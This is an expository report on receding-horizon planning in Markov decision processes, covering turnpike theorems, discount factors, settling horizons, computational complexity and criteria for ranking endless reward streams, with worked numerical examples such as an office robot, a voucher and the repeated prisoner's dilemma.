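# Receding-horizon planning and how agents behave as their planning window grows

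## What is receding-horizon planning, and in what senses can the window grow?

Receding-horizon planning is a way of choosing actions one at a time with limited foresight. The planner works out the best course over a window of a fixed number of steps, carries out only the first step, observes the result, and plans again from there over a window of the same length. The number of steps in the window is called the horizon. The method is called "receding" because the end of the window moves one step further off with every step the planner takes. Engineers who run chemical plants and robots this way call it model predictive control (MPC), and chess programs choose their moves in much the same way.

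### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that once you know the present state and action, the earlier history doesn't improve your forecast. The modeller can still account for history that matters by including it in the state. For example, if it matters how long the mail has been in the box, the modeller can add that time to the state, though this increases the number of states.

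The mail example comes from *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999), which uses an office robot throughout. In a simplified version, the user has asked for coffee and has mail to collect. The robot can fetch mail, deliver mail, fetch coffee or deliver coffee. Every action always succeeds except delivering coffee, which succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. The robot earns a reward of 1 in every state where no mail is outstanding and 3 in every state where no coffee request is outstanding.

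A plan for this robot is a list of actions, such as fetch coffee, hand it over, fetch the mail. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as "if you are still holding the coffee, try again". If the agent knows the starting state and can predict every effect, a plan does as well as any policy. A plan does worse here because a robot following the list goes to fetch the mail whether or not the user got the coffee. A policy may also depend on how many steps remain, and the best policy over a finite number of steps usually does. A policy that doesn't depend on the time step is called stationary.

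### Working backwards from the end

To find the best policy for a fixed number of steps, one starts at the end. With no steps left, a state is worth its own reward. With t steps left, it is worth its own reward plus the expected worth of the next state, with t − 1 steps left, under the best available action:

$$V_t(s) = R(s) + \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{t-1}(s')$$

This procedure is called backward induction. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2023) gives a computer-checked proof that it finds an optimal policy.

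Suppose the robot's hands are empty, mail is waiting and coffee has been requested. With one step left, it can fetch something but not deliver it, so every choice is worth 0. If it already held the mail with one step left, it could deliver it for a reward of 1. If it held the coffee, trying to deliver it would be worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. With two steps left, fetching the mail is therefore worth 1 and fetching the coffee is worth 0.9, so the robot goes for the mail.

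With three steps left, the robot has time for a second attempt at the coffee. If the first attempt succeeds, the robot receives a reward of 3 in each of two successive states, for a total of 6. If it fails, the robot can try once more, and that try is worth 0.9. Fetching coffee is now worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 2.43. Delivering the mail is certain to succeed and gives a reward of 1 in each of two successive states, for a total of 2, so the robot goes for the coffee.

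| Steps left | Worth of fetching mail first | Worth of fetching coffee first | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | either |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | mail |
| 3 | 2 | 2.43 | coffee |
| 4 | 3.9 | 4.70 | coffee |

Planning one step further ahead reverses the choice. Boutilier and colleagues observe that coffee also comes first for every longer horizon.

### The loop

Working backwards from the end of a chess game, or from the end of a refinery's life, is out of the question. The receding-horizon planner settles for less and repeats it:

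1. Observe the current state.
2. Find the best course for the next N steps from that state.
3. Carry out its first action and throw the rest away.
4. Go back to 1.

The tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) follows this procedure and limits the states and inputs in the predicted steps. *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013) traces the idea to a 1963 paper by Propoi. Others reinvented it several times that decade, but computers were too slow for it to have much effect. It caught on in the 1970s in chemical process control, where processes are slow enough for a computer to finish each round of planning in time. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the loop adds feedback to planning while keeping the computation manageable.

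Chess programs also use receding-horizon planning, though they came to it separately. In 1950 Claude Shannon pointed out that a search to the end of the game would in principle settle whether the opening position is a win, a loss or a draw, but that nobody could ever finish the computation. He proposed looking a few moves ahead and scoring the positions found there. All the major programs still do this, as Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas recount in *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout* (2024). After each move and the opponent's reply, the program searches again. In *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Bertsekas (2024) finds the design of AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, very similar to that of MPC because both optimise over a truncated window and add an estimate of what lies beyond it (in MPC, the terminal cost). Bertsekas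 also notes that AlphaZero plans against an adversary, while the usual MPC controller plans for a system with known behaviour.

Within the window, a planner may look for a plan (a fixed sequence of actions) or a policy. A plan is easier to compute, but *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that it can make the forecast far too pessimistic, because it leaves out the corrections the agent will make when something goes wrong.

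### The path is not any of the plans

The agent's actual path is a series of first steps, each from a different plan. The path differs from the plans partly because of surprises. If the robot plans on a delivery and the delivery fails, for example, the next plan has to start from the same place. But the path can differ even without surprises, because every new window includes one step that the previous window left out, and that step can change what is best now. For this reason, *Dissipativity and optimal control* (2021) draws the path and the successive predictions as separate curves even in the ideal case, where the model matches the world exactly.

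*ReHoPER* (2026) measures how often replanning changes what an AI model does next. It applies receding-horizon planning to step-by-step reasoning, in which the model plans its next intermediate questions, and compares the next question in the old plan with the one ranked first after replanning. Replanning frequently changes the question, but on a task that proceeds naturally word by word, the planned question often stays the same.

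The path an agent follows can differ completely from its plans. In an example adapted from Hutter (2006), *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, an agent has a voucher that it can cash once. The voucher is worth 1/2 on day 1, 2/3 on day 2, 3/4 on day 3, and so on, always rising but never reaching 1. Nothing is left to chance, and the agent's model is correct. The agent plans two days at a time. On day 1 it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 tomorrow, and plans to cash the voucher tomorrow. On day 2 it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 tomorrow, and waits again. This repeats every day, so the agent never cashes the voucher and gets nothing, even though every plan it makes includes cashing it.

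### Fading windows and endless averages

A window of N steps counts rewards in full up to step N and ignores any that come later. The other common device is a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 is worth 0.95 one step from now and about 0.90 two steps from now. The weights of all steps from now on add up to 1/(1 − γ), here 20, so even an endless stream of bounded rewards has a finite total. The discount factor can also be read as the probability of surviving each step. A robot that has a 5% chance of breaking down at each step, and has no other reason to discount later rewards, should behave like one with γ = 0.95.

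Discounting has no cut-off, but the discount factor determines roughly how far ahead the agent plans. Hutter defines the effective horizon as the number of steps within which half of the agent's total weight on the future falls. For a constant discount factor γ, this is ln 2 / ln(1/γ), which gives 13.5 steps (14 when rounded up) at γ = 0.95, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. The one-half threshold is a convention. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the horizon must instead cover all but a small share ε of the weight, which gives 90 steps for γ = 0.95 and ε = 1%.

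So an effective horizon of 14 differs from a window of 14. A reward of 1,000 that is 90 steps away is still worth about 9.9 to the discounting agent, more than a reward of 9 today, while a planner with a 14-step window gives it no weight.

The average reward drops the preference for early rewards. It is the long-run mean per step, found by adding up the first n rewards, dividing by n, and letting n grow without limit. This suits a machine that runs indefinitely, but it ignores any finite delay. If one robot earns 4 at every step, and another earns nothing for a million steps and then 4 at every step, both have an average of 4. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* makes the general point that changing finitely many rewards does not change an infinite average. The average may also fail to exist. If rewards of 1 and 0 come in runs that double in length (one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and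 so on), the running mean keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

### Four meanings of "a longer horizon"

The phrase "a longer horizon" covers at least four situations, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The most common use compares different agents, each with a fixed window. Agents with windows of 1, 2, 3 and so on all start in the same state, and the comparison shows how their choices differ. The robot's table can be read this way, row by row.

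A single agent's window might also lengthen with age. Hutter suggests that people roughly fit this pattern, since someone aged k seldom plans much more than k years ahead. Such an agent makes its early decisions with little foresight and still faces their consequences later, when it plans further ahead.

With a fixed end date, the window instead shrinks as time passes. An agent that will stop after day 10 plans over ten days on day 1 but only one day on day 10. In this case, a longer horizon means a later end date.

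Finally, the window can stay the same while the run or test gets longer. In a two-step test, the robot with a two-step window fetches and delivers the mail and shows no interest in coffee. In a longer test, it sets off for the coffee on the third step, although nothing about the robot has changed.

The voucher shows how badly a result about one of these cases can fail in another.

| Agent | What it does | What it gets |
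|---|---|---|
| Window of 1 day | cashes on day 1 | 0.50 |
| Window of 2 days, or any longer fixed window | never cashes | 0 |
| Window that starts at 2 days and lengthens with age | never cashes | 0 |
| End date after day 10 | cashes on day 10 | 0.91 |
| End date after day 100 | cashes on day 100 | 0.99 |
| Discount factor 0.95, no end date | cashes on day 4 | 0.80 |

The last column gives the voucher's face value on the day, before discounting. With a fixed end date, a longer horizon helps because the agent waits longer and collects more. With a window that moves along with the agent, going from one day to two makes the agent wait forever, and lengthening the window further doesn't fix this. An observer who watches the two-day planner for one day sees what looks like sensible patience. A longer test can show that the agent keeps waiting, but no finite test can rule out that it will cash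 the voucher the next day.

The rest of this report addresses two questions. The first is whether the agent's choices converge as the window grows, and whether the choices they converge to are good. In the voucher example, the first action converges immediately, since the agent chooses to wait with any window of two days or more. But an agent that replans this way and waits every day earns less than one that plans only for today.

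The other question is whether an agent that stays safe, meaning out of states the designer has ruled out, remains safe past the period that was checked. An MPC planner checks its limits only at the steps inside its window, and a tester checks them only for the length of the test. Whether the agent also respects them at step N + 1, or on the day after the test ends, depends on conditions that neither check covered.

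## Does the best first action settle down as the horizon gets longer?

The office robot's best first action does settle, since coffee comes first whenever three or more steps remain. In other problems, each extra step could reveal something new and change the best first action again. Whether this can continue forever depends mostly on discounting. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the best first action always settles, apart from ties, if the discount factor is below 1, but it may never settle without discounting.

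Results of this kind are called turnpike theorems. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2012) traces them to work by Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow on economic growth. Long optimal growth plans run close to one best path for most of their length, much as a driver on a long journey joins the motorway early and leaves it near the end, wherever the journey starts and finishes. In the MDP version, the best current action does not depend on the exact number of steps remaining, once that number is large enough.

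### The theorem with discounting

Shapiro (1968), in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model*, proved that in a finite discounted MDP there is a horizon beyond which every optimal first action is also optimal for the infinite-horizon problem. The proof here follows Piunovskiy's (2021) modern version in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*.

Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let γ be the discount factor. Write V(s) for the most an agent can expect to collect from state s if it never stops, and Vₙ(s) for the most it can expect in n steps, with V₀ = 0. The worth of taking action a first, with n steps left, is

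$$Q_n(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{n-1}(s')$$

and Vₙ(s) is the largest of these numbers over the available actions. Replacing Vₙ₋₁ by V on the right gives Q(s,a), the worth of the action in the endless problem.

The proof needs two facts. The first is that the finite-horizon values converge to the infinite-horizon values at a known rate. Suppose Vₙ₋₁ differs from V by at most e in every state. Averaging over next states can't increase this error, and discounting multiplies it by γ, so Qₙ differs from Q by at most γe. Taking the best action doesn't increase the error either, so each extra step multiplies the largest error by at most γ, which makes the operation a contraction. The error starts at no more than 1/(1 − γ), the largest discounted total that an endless stream of rewards can have, so after n steps it is at most γⁿ/(1 − γ).

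The other fact is that, in the endless problem, every action that isn't optimal falls short of the best one in its state by more than zero. Because there are only finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest shortfall, D, which is also more than zero.

Now compare an optimal action with an inferior one when n steps remain. The inferior action can come out on top only if the errors in the two estimates make up for its shortfall, and together the errors amount to at most 2γⁿ/(1 − γ). Once that is less than D, no inferior action can win. This happens for every horizon above

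$$K = \frac{\ln\!\big(2/((1-\gamma)D)\big)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

For D = 0.01, this is roughly 72 steps at γ = 0.9, 985 at γ = 0.99 and 12,200 at γ = 0.999.

The formula includes a factor of 2 because some finite-horizon values may be too high and others too low. This can happen if the planner adds its own estimate of the rewards after the window ends. If it adds no estimate and no reward is negative, the values can only be too low, so the factor of 2 can be removed. Removing it shortens the bound by exactly Hutter's effective horizon, about 7 steps at γ = 0.9.

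A receding-horizon planner with a window longer than K therefore picks, at every step, an action that an infinite-horizon planner could also have picked. Feinberg and He (2025), in *Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs*, treat this as the justification for planning over a rolling window. They also point out that, as the horizon grows, the computation can produce an optimal policy at one horizon, a suboptimal one at the next, and the optimal one again later, so an engineer who lengthens the window only until the first action looks right may stop too early.

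Feinberg and Lewis (2018) proved in *On the Convergence of Optimal Actions for Markov Decision Processes* that optimal actions still converge for a wide class of discounted problems with infinitely many states. Their main application is a shop that reorders when its stock falls below one threshold and fills it up to another. But with a continuous range of actions, there may be no smallest shortfall D, so the best order size can approach its limit without ever reaching it.

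### How long the settling takes

Suppose the owner of a machine can sell it now for 1, or keep it and collect a rent of 0.12 at every later step. With a one-step planning window, the owner sells because no rent arrives within it. Whether a longer window changes the decision depends on the discount factor.

| Discount factor | Worth of keeping the machine for ever | Best choice in the endless problem | Window from which the first action agrees with it | Window that the formula guarantees |
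|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.97 | sell | 1 | 56 |
| 0.89286 | 1.00003 | keep | 93 | 118 |
| 0.893 | 1.0015 | keep | 59 | 84 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | keep | 26 | 53 |
| 0.99 | 11.88 | keep | 10 | 290 |
| 0.999 | 119.88 | keep | 10 | 2,822 |

Between the first row and the next, the discount factor rises by less than 0.003, but the settling time goes from 1 step to 93. This happens because selling and keeping are equally good in the infinite-horizon problem at γ = 1/1.12, or about 0.892857. Just above that value, keeping is only slightly better, so the horizon must include many rent payments before keeping comes out ahead. As γ approaches the tie from above, the settling time grows without limit.

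Lewis and Paul (2019) proved in *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* that nearly every finite MDP has discount factors like this, and that the settling time grows without limit near them. They warn that when practitioners estimate a discount factor and then choose a window to match it, a small error in the estimate can change the required window enormously.

Feinberg and He's results make the problem look less common, because the troublesome discount factors fit in a set whose total length can be made as small as one likes. Outside that set, the range from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, and the settling time is constant on each. If the computation is slow to settle, changing the discount factor slightly may speed it up. For sufficiently small discount factors, the settling time is no more than the number of states.

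Choosing the wrong action near a tie also loses little reward. At γ = 0.89286, an owner who sells the machine by mistake loses 0.00003. But selling and keeping the machine are quite different actions, so a tiny loss of reward can accompany a large error in predicting what the owner will do.

In the last two rows, the formula's bound grows about tenfold while the actual settling time stays at 10. The bound always goes to infinity as γ approaches 1, because 1 − γ and ln(1/γ) both go to zero. For the machine, this growth is an artefact of the proof, which allows for the worst possible future, whereas nine rent payments exceed the sale price whatever happens afterwards. Morton and Wecker (1977), in *Discounting, Ergodicity and Convergence for Markov Decision Processes*, make the general point that how quickly policies settle depends on how quickly the differences in value between states settle,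 not on the discount factor alone. These differences can converge much faster than the total values.

In other problems the settling time goes to infinity. Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, gives an example adapted from Denardo and Miller. An agent chooses once between left and right, then alternates between two states whatever it does, collecting 2 on leaving one and 0 on leaving the other. Its rewards are 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on if it goes left, and c, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on if it goes right, where c is a number between 0 and 2.

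When c = 0.5, left is ahead in the endless discounted problem by 2/(1 + γ) − 0.5, which is more than 0.5 for every γ below 1, so the two actions are not nearly tied. But with a window of two steps, the agent compares 2 with 0.5 + 2γ and goes right whenever γ exceeds 0.75. An even window favors right because it always ends just after a payment on the right-hand stream and just before the next one on the left. Right loses that advantage only when discounting has made the last payment small enough.

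| Discount factor | Last window at which right is best | Left is best from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 693 |

Up to that point, the best first action is left for odd windows and right for even ones. At γ = 0.9, a planner chooses correctly with a window of one step, incorrectly with two, and correctly again with three. This is the simplest form of Feinberg and He's trap.

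The example also shows what can happen in a tie, which the theorem leaves open. If c equals exactly 2/(1 + γ), which is about 1.05 at γ = 0.9, the two streams are equally good in the endless problem. The best first action then keeps flipping as the finite window grows, by ever smaller margins. This does not reduce the agent's return in the endless problem, where both actions are optimal, but predicting which one it will take requires knowing whether its window is odd or even.

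### Without discounting

At γ = 1 the contraction is gone, so an extra step no longer shrinks the errors. If every reward is positive, the totals grow without limit. In the left-or-right example with c = 0.5, the accumulated rewards are as follows.

| Window | Total after going left | Total after going right | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | left |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | right |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 | left |
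| 4 | 4 | 4.5 | right |
| 5 | 6 | 4.5 | left |

For any c between 0 and 2, left is ahead by 2 − c at every odd horizon and right is ahead by c at every even one. The margins never shrink, and there is no horizon after which the choice stays put. Both streams have a long-run average of 1 per step, so the average can't settle the matter either. (What "best" should mean in such a case is the subject of the next section.)

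A turnpike theorem does hold without discounting under an extra condition. Consider Vₙ₊₁(s) − Vₙ(s), the worth of one more step to an agent in state s. Piunovskiy's condition is that, as n grows, this becomes the same for every state. In symbols, the span of the differences, meaning the largest minus the smallest, goes to zero:

$$\max_s\,[V_{n+1}(s)-V_n(s)]\;-\;\min_s\,[V_{n+1}(s)-V_n(s)]\;\to\;0$$

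If the best first action settles down as the horizon grows, then there is a fixed number K such that, for any horizon T longer than K steps, the best decision rule at each of the first T − K steps would also earn the highest possible average reward if the agent used it forever.

The proof again compares a shrinking error with a fixed gap. If an agent forever follows the rule that is best with n + 1 steps left, its average reward lies between the smallest and largest of the differences Vₙ₊₁(s) − Vₙ(s). The best average any rule can earn lies in the same range. Since there are only finitely many rules, every inferior one falls short of the best average by at least some fixed amount. Once the span (the largest difference minus the smallest) is below that amount, the chosen rule can't be inferior.

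In the left-or-right example, one more step is worth 2 in one of the alternating states and 0 in the other. These values swap at the next horizon, so the span stays at 2. This happens because the states alternate strictly, and a little randomness prevents it. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of staying in its current state at each step, and receives a reward of 2 for each step it starts in the rewarding state. With c = 0.5, right is ahead by 0.5 for a window of two steps and by 0.18 for four. Left is better for every window of five or more steps. Its lead is 0.02 at six steps and eventually approaches 0.39. The difference between the states in the value of one more step now shrinks by a fifth with each added step, even without discounting.

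Piunovskiy's general result is that the span goes to zero if the best average is the same from every starting state and no rule that achieves it makes the system run in a fixed cycle. Even then, the theorem only guarantees that the first action is one of those with the best average. There may be many such actions, because a finite delay doesn't change the average.

### A best first action that is not efficient on average

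In the left-or-right example, the agent flips between choices that each earn the best average. Piunovskiy also constructs a case in which the agent keeps returning to an action that does not earn the best average, so the turnpike property itself fails.

Suppose an agent has a stock of units to use up and can act as long as the stock has not gone below zero. A steady action uses 2 units and gives a reward of 2. A risky action gives a reward of 2.2 and uses 2 or 3 units with equal probability. The steady action earns 1 per unit, and the risky one earns 2.2/2.5 = 0.88. Even so, the agent's best first action does not settle on the steady one as the stock grows. This contradicts a conjecture by the mathematician Isaac Sonin that, in problems of this kind, the action with the best return per unit is always the best first action once the stock is large enough.

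| Stock | Total if the agent starts with the steady action | Total if it starts with the risky action | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 4.4 | risky |
| 4 | 6.2 | 5.4 | steady |
| 5 | 6.4 | 6.5 | risky |
| 6 | 8.2 | 7.5 | steady |
| 7 | 8.5 | 8.55 | risky |
| 8 | 10.2 | 9.55 | steady |

A stock of 5 allows three steady actions, starting from 5, 3 and 1. A stock of 4 also allows three, starting from 4, 2 and 0, so steady actions waste one unit of an odd stock. The risky action lets the agent gamble with that spare unit and earn an extra 0.2 each time, until a 3 comes up and the stock becomes even. An even stock has no spare unit, so the agent would lose a later payment if a 3 came up. Steady actions never change whether the stock is odd or even, so the effect persists however large the stock is. The risky action's advantage at odd stocks halves with every two extra units but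 never reaches zero.

Piunovskiy connects this with the undiscounted theorem by dividing the stock into blocks of three, with the number of blocks as the horizon and the remainder as the state. As the horizon grows, the best decision rule alternates between two rules, one for odd and one for even numbers of blocks. The agent earns the best average by using both in turn, but not by following only one. Piunovskiy identifies this as a case of Parrondo's paradox, in which a mixture of losing strategies wins. With the numbers used here, the span approaches 1.2 instead of zero, so the theorem doesn't apply.

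In the left-or-right example, an observer who knows which actions earn the best average has the right list of candidates for the best first action, even though the choice between them depends on whether the window's length is odd or even. In the stock example, that list contains only the steady action in every state, and the observer would be wrong about half of all stocks, however large.

### How much of the future the planner has to know

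So far the rewards and transition probabilities have been the same at every step. If they change over time, they have to be forecast, and the question becomes how far ahead the forecast must reach. In *Conditions for the Existence of Planning Horizons*, Bean and Smith (1984) proved that, for a broad class of discounted problems with finitely many choices at each decision time, some finite-horizon version of the problem has the same first decision as an optimal infinite-horizon plan. If the optimal infinite-horizon plan eventually repeats in a cycle, it is unique for almost all interest rates, and a planning horizon exists.

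Cheevaprawatdomrong, Schochetman and colleagues (2005), in *Solution and Forecast Horizons for Infinite Horizon Nonhomogeneous Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish two kinds of horizon. A solution horizon is long enough for the finite problem to give the right first decision, or one as close to it as desired. A forecast horizon is long enough that no data from beyond it could affect whether the first decision is optimal. A planner may have reached a solution horizon without being able to tell, because confirming it could require an infinite forecast.

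With rewards between 0 and 1, a simple check can establish a forecast horizon using only information from inside the window. Rewards after step N add between 0 and γᴺ/(1 − γ) to a plan's value. At γ = 0.9 and N = 30, the upper limit is about 0.42. If the best 30-step plan that starts with action a beats the best 30-step plan that starts with any other action by more than 0.42, then a is the right first action whatever happens after step 30.

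Unlike the formula for K, this check does not require D, which can be known only by solving the endless problem. However, the check needs a longer window. At γ = 0.9, the owner of the machine makes the right choice from a window of 26 steps, but the check can confirm it only from 47. With shorter windows, it cannot rule out that very high later rewards for an owner who had sold would reverse the decision.

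Any such check fails when first actions are exactly tied. Suppose two roads each give a reward of 1 per day forever, except that one will close for repairs on some distant day and give nothing that day. A traveller who has taken one road can never switch to the other. The traveller should take the road that stays open, but a forecast of any fixed length may end before the repairs begin. Cheevaprawatdomrong and colleagues call a problem well-posed, roughly, if a finite amount of data determines an optimal first decision. They use the sale of an asset to show how ties arise. At certain holding costs, accepting any offer is exactly as good as waiting for the higher of two possible offers. A slight change in the holding cost from some remote date onwards breaks the tie.

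A unique best first decision guarantees that a forecast horizon exists, but uniqueness is usually hard to establish. Cheevaprawatdomrong and colleagues instead make assumptions about order, such as that in production planning, making more today tends to leave more stock tomorrow. Under such assumptions, their algorithm finds a forecast horizon in finite time whenever the problem is well-posed.

### Computing the choice at very long horizons

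If the best first action depends only on whether the horizon is odd or even, it is easy to predict at any horizon. But Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) proved in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* that there is no efficient general method for finite MDPs that gives the best first action at a long horizon, such as a billion steps, without working through all the shorter ones.

The problem is to decide whether a given action is an optimal first step in an MDP, from a given starting state and with a horizon of H steps. How hard this is depends on how H is written. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that backward induction is efficient when H is not much larger than the description of the MDP. But when H is written in binary, a hundred digits are enough for a horizon of about 10³⁰ steps, and backward induction has to go through every one of them.

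Balaji and colleagues proved that the problem is EXPTIME-complete when H is written in binary. It can therefore be solved in time exponential in the length of the input, and every problem solvable in exponential time can be translated into it in polynomial time. Some of those problems provably can't be solved in polynomial time, so this one can't be either.

The proof turns the question of whether a computer program halts within exponentially many steps into a question about an MDP. It encodes the program's memory in the sizes of numbers, reproduces the program's operations with additions and maxima, and builds an MDP whose backward induction performs the same arithmetic. The best first action at horizon H then depends on what the program does. The result holds even for an agent that only maximises its chance of reaching a target state within H steps.

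An optimal policy for a long finite horizon depends on the number of steps left, and researchers had hoped that this dependence would always have a compact description that is easy to evaluate. The proof also shows that some MDPs have no such optimal policy, unless two classes of problems that most theorists believe to be different are the same. The infinite-horizon discounted problem is easier in this respect because it always has an optimal stationary policy, and linear programming can find one in polynomial time.

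This means that an agent's choices at horizons 1 to 1,000 give no generally reliable shortcut for predicting its choice at horizon 10³⁰, even to someone who has the complete MDP. But the result concerns the worst case and enormous horizons. For a small MDP and a horizon of a million, an ordinary computer can run the backward induction.

Tseng (1990), in *Solving H-Horizon, Stationary Markov Decision Problems in Time Proportional to Log(H)*, gave an algorithm for discounted problems. Its running time grows only with the logarithm of the horizon H and with 1/(1 − γ). It finds a policy as close to optimal as desired, or an exactly optimal one under an additional stability assumption. The running time can be this short because of the turnpike theorem. If the horizon is far beyond K and there are no ties, the first action is the same as in the infinite-horizon problem, so the steps in between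 need no separate treatment.

### When another player looks ahead as well

All these results concern a single agent in an environment with no other planners. With two agents, the first action can be the same at every finite horizon even though the infinite-horizon problem doesn't require it. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

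In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0). If the players meet for a known number of rounds, say 100, both defect in round 100 because no rounds follow it. Both can foresee this in round 99, and nothing they do then can change it, so they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to the first. Backward induction therefore gives defection in every round, whether there are 100 rounds or a million, with or without discounting.

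This argument starts from the last round, so it does not apply to a game without one. Suppose each player follows the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever". Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects now gets 5 once and then 1 per round, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever γ is 0.5 or more. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 30 for cooperating and 14 for defecting. Two players who follow this rule are then in equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Constant defection is still an equilibrium of the endless game too.

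The discounted turnpike theorem rules out such a jump for a single agent, because whatever happens at step 100 can change the value of today's actions only slightly. In the game, however, the last round determines whether a player can credibly promise to reward cooperation in the round before it. That in turn determines whether such a promise is credible one round earlier, and so on back to the first round, with no weakening of the effect.

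Having two players isn't enough to cause this. Kolokoltsov and Yang prove turnpike theorems for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. All equilibria of such a game give a player the same payoff, so making the game endless can't add a better one. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can gain, but only if each expects the other's future behaviour to depend on what happens now.

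Receding-horizon players never cooperate if each of them solves the game afresh every round over the next N rounds and treats round N as the last. Whatever the value of N, they reason backward from that final round and defect now, and they do the same in every later round as the window moves forward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, each player collects a discounted total of 10 from a game that has no last round, while cooperation would have brought 30.

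## What counts as best when there is no last period?

An agent in the left-or-right example collects an infinite total whichever way it goes, so it can't choose by looking for the largest total. Economists met the same problem with saving. In 1928 Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save if its history has no end, and he refused to give less weight to the welfare of later generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* describes his model as having no uncertainty and a single commodity that never wears out, which labour uses to produce output at each date.

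Ramsey assumed that welfare has a highest attainable level, which he called bliss, and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it. Suppose bliss is 10 per period. A plan that yields 4 and then 10 forever falls short by 6 in total. A plan that yields 7, then 9, then 10 forever falls short by 4, so it is better. The method fails when plans approach bliss too slowly, because the total shortfall can then be infinite, as it is when the shortfalls are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

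In the 1960s Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, Hiroshi Atsumi and David Gale compared the accumulated welfare of two plans directly, without measuring either against bliss. One plan overtakes another if its total is ahead at every sufficiently long horizon. In the example, the 7, 9, 10 plan is ahead by 3 after one period and by 2 after every later one, so it overtakes the other. *An Axiomatic Basis for the Ramsey-Weizsacker Overtaking Criterion* (Brock, 1970) gives axioms for the criterion. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) identifies the turnpike phenomenon already in Ramsey's paper.

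Gale's cake problem shows that the overtaking criterion can fail to pick a best plan. A person must divide one cake over infinitely many days, and a slice of size x gives √x units of pleasure. Any plan with unequal slices on two days is worse than one that evens out those two slices, because evening them out gives a higher running total of pleasure from the later day onwards. The only plan with equal slices every day is to eat nothing, which is worse than eating any cake at all.

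### Six ways to compare endless streams

Let u and v be the streams of expected rewards that two policies produce, and let D be the lead of u over v after T steps:

$$D_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (u_t - v_t)$$

The main criteria differ in what they require of this lead. In the table, lim inf is the lowest level that a quantity keeps returning to in the long run, and lim sup is the highest.

| Criterion | u is at least as good as v if |
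|---|---|
| Average reward | lim inf of D_T / T ≥ 0 |
| Overtaking | lim inf of D_T ≥ 0 |
| Sporadic overtaking | lim sup of D_T ≥ 0 |
| Average overtaking | lim inf of (D_1 + … + D_T) / T ≥ 0 |
| 0-discount | lim inf of Σ γᵗ(u_t − v_t) ≥ 0 as γ rises to 1 |
| Blackwell | Σ γᵗ(u_t − v_t) ≥ 0 for every γ sufficiently close to 1 |

A policy is optimal under one of these criteria if its stream is at least as good as every other policy's from every starting state.

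Authors use "overtaking optimal" in two senses. In operations research, an overtaking optimal policy usually has to match or beat every rival. In growth economics, it often only has to avoid being beaten, which is much easier. Jonsson points out that in the left-or-right example, no policy is optimal in the first sense and every policy is optimal in the second. Proving that a plan is "overtaking optimal" may therefore establish very little.

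The weaker sense is close to sporadic overtaking, under which a policy only has to do at least as well as each rival at infinitely many horizons. This does not give a consistent ranking. Suppose policy A leads policy B by 1 at odd horizons and trails it by 2 at even ones, while B trails policy C by 2 at odd horizons and leads it by 1 at even ones. Then A is sporadically as good as B, and B is sporadically as good as C, but A trails C by 1 at every horizon.

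### What the criteria choose in the left-or-right example

The lead of left (2, 0, 2, 0, …) over right (c, 2, 0, 2, …) alternates between 2 − c and −c.

| Criterion | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 1.5 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | tie | tie | tie | tie |
| Overtaking | no optimum | no optimum | no optimum | right |
| Sporadic overtaking | both | both | both | right |
| Average overtaking | left | tie | right | right |
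| 0-discount | left | tie | right | right |
| Blackwell | left | left | right | right |

The average reward is the same whichever way the agent goes, even if going right gives an immediate reward of a million. The overtaking criterion is instead too demanding, and no policy meets it for any c between 0 and 2. Adding the 10% chance of staying put, which made the first action settle in the previous section, also gives this example an overtaking optimal policy, because the lead then converges. Randomness does not always ensure that such a policy exists, though. Jonsson cites a counterexample by Nowak and Vega-Amaya, an ergodic MDP with no overtaking optimal policy. Ergodic means roughly that the system keeps returning to the same set of states whatever the policy.

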